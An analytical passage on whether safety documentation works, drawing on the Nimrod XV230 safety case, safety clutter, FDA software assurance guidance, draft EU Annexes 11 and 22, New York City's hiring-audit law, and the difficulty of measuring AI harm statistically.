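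In Joon Noh and colleagues (2025) matched generic drugs made in India with drugs made in the United States that had the same active ingredient, dose and form, and counted reports of serious adverse events, such as hospital stays, disabilities and deaths. The Indian-made drugs had about 54% more reports. Most of the gap came from older generics, where price competition and the pressure to cut costs are greatest.

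That is a worrying result, but it rests on reports that doctors, patients and companies choose whether to submit, and a report does not establish that the drug caused the harm. Matching also can't rule out every difference between the companies or the patients who receive their drugs. Above all, the same American manufacturing rules applied to both groups. If the gap is real, the rules did not produce equal quality, perhaps because inspectors enforced them less effectively in India, where plants had weeks of warning. The study can't show whether the gap would have been larger without any rules.

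### The Nimrod safety case

Documents can also do harm if people trust them in place of the work. In September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot duct in a part of the aircraft with no fire protection. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the fleet, a document meant to identify every serious hazard and argue from evidence that the aircraft is safe enough to fly.

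In an official review of the loss published in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the beginning that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a way to document that belief. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. Nobody had properly assessed the hazard from the hot duct. QinetiQ, the independent adviser that should have caught these problems, supported the work without properly reading the reports.

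The Nimrod review concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. The accident is therefore evidence that good documentation can improve safety, as well as that bad documentation can harm it. The safety case was worse than a waste of money because people believed it and stopped asking whether the fleet was safe. Haddon-Cave proposed calling such documents "risk cases", since a writer asked to describe risk is less likely to start from the conclusion that the aircraft is safe. He also wanted them to be short and written by people who knew the aircraft.

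One accident can't show how often safety cases go wrong. The aircraft had carried the design flaw for decades, and the flaw might have gone undetected even without a safety case. But the mistake is easy to repeat in an AI risk report. A developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe may treat that record as proof that the eleventh is safe, even though the eleventh can do things the others could not.

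### Safety clutter and software testing

Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues (2018) coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. They describe clutter building up because a manager can quickly add a form after an accident and be seen to have responded, while anyone who wants to remove it has to argue that it is useless and take the blame if another accident follows. It also builds up when organisations apply a form written for dangerous jobs to harmless ones, so that an electrician and an office worker changing a light bulb complete the same risk assessment.

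Clutter takes up workers' time. It may also teach them that safety forms are meaningless, so that they rush through the few that matter. This account is persuasive, but it comes mainly from observing and interviewing people at work. The researchers did not measure whether sites with more clutter have more accidents. It is also hard to know in advance which documents are clutter, since a record that nobody has needed for years may later expose a fraud, as Able Laboratories' audit trail did when inspectors opened it.

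Regulators have started to take the burden of validation paperwork seriously. In September 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on computer software assurance, which covers the software that medical-device makers use in production and quality systems. Many firms had been concentrating on validation documents that would satisfy an inspector and doing too little to test whether the software worked. Under the guidance, a manufacturer should first decide what the software is for, and then whether a failure could foreseeably endanger a patient.

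If the software controls a steriliser, the manufacturer should test it against a detailed script and record the results in similar detail. If it only tracks staff training, a tester can spend an hour trying to make it fail and write a short note of what happened. Either way, the record has to cover the intended use, the risk, the tests, the problems found and the conclusion, with a name and a date. The FDA also encourages firms to rely on logs the software already produces instead of pasting screenshots into a report. That should take less work and make the record more trustworthy, because logs come directly from the system rather than through someone who wants the software to pass.

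No study has yet measured whether software failures fall when firms follow the FDA guidance. The approach depends heavily on the manufacturer's own judgement of risk, so a firm that wants to do less testing can call its software low-risk. The guidance suggests that an experienced regulator believes paperwork was displacing testing. That belief is some evidence, but the FDA did not run an experiment to test it.

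In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft revision of Annex 11, its rules on computerised systems in drug manufacturing, and a draft of a new Annex 22 on AI, with comments open until October. The revision would lengthen Annex 11 from about 5 pages to 19. Under the draft Annex 22, plants could use AI in critical tasks only if the model is fixed and always gives the same output for the same input, which rules out chatbots and other generative models for those tasks. Plants would also have to set acceptance criteria before testing, keep the test data separate from the training data, and show that the model performs at least as well as the process it replaces.

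The American and European approaches are less opposed than one would guess from the page counts. Most of the requirements in the draft Annex 22 concern how to run a test, and a plant could truthfully complete the paperwork only if it had run a proper one. The extra pages could therefore be worth having.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has provided the nearest thing to an outcome trial of AI documentation. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers who use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias within the year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

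The central number in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If the software recommends 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a low one, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

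Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents, searching as a job applicant might. The students found 18 published audits (5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody can calculate the compliance rate, because the number of employers the law covers is unknown. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. An employer whose recruiters can overrule the software may decide that the software is not covered, and doesn't have to publish or explain that decision. The 18 audits would mean 60% compliance if 30 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 6% if 300 did.

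The researchers called this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit doesn't show whether the employer broke the law, decided it was exempt or used no such software. Employers also have an incentive to withhold bad results. An employer that commissions an audit and gets a ratio of 0.6 can reconsider whether its recruiters rely on the software, conclude that they don't, and publish nothing. The published audits may therefore be the favourable ones.

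The city was poorly equipped to find out. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the agency enforcing the law relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Most applicants can't tell whether software rejected them, so few would know they had grounds to complain. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to ask about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls went to the wrong place. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

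Neither study measured whether the law made hiring fairer. That would require data on who applied and who got the job at covered and uncovered employers, before and after July 2023. But the law is unlikely to reduce bias through audits that very few employers publish, so the early evidence suggests it has had little effect.

The state laws on frontier AI avoid the worst of this problem. An employer can argue that its recruiters make the decisions, but a large AI developer has little room to dispute whether it meets the thresholds for revenue and computing power. It could still train a model with computing power just below the threshold, much as the Massachusetts plants kept their use of a chemical just below theirs.

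### Measuring harm from AI

No study has yet linked AI safety documentation to fewer harms. California's law, the oldest of the state laws, had been in force for only eleven months by December 2026.

More time will help less with AI than it did with toxic chemicals. Bennear could compare thousands of plants under the planning laws with thousands of others because each plant is in a single state. The largest AI developers sell in every state and publish one framework for all of them, so there is no comparable company in Ohio that is free of California's law. Smaller developers escape the heavier duties, but they also build weaker models, so a difference in harm between the two groups would reflect the models more than the paperwork.

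Serious incidents are also rare. Suppose the whole industry has four in an average year and a law halves that to two. Researchers would need about 12 years of data from before the law and 12 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance. The comparison would also require models to stay equally dangerous and developers to keep noticing the same share of incidents for all 24 years. A law that made developers read their logs would raise that share, so its first visible effect would probably be a rise in reported incidents.
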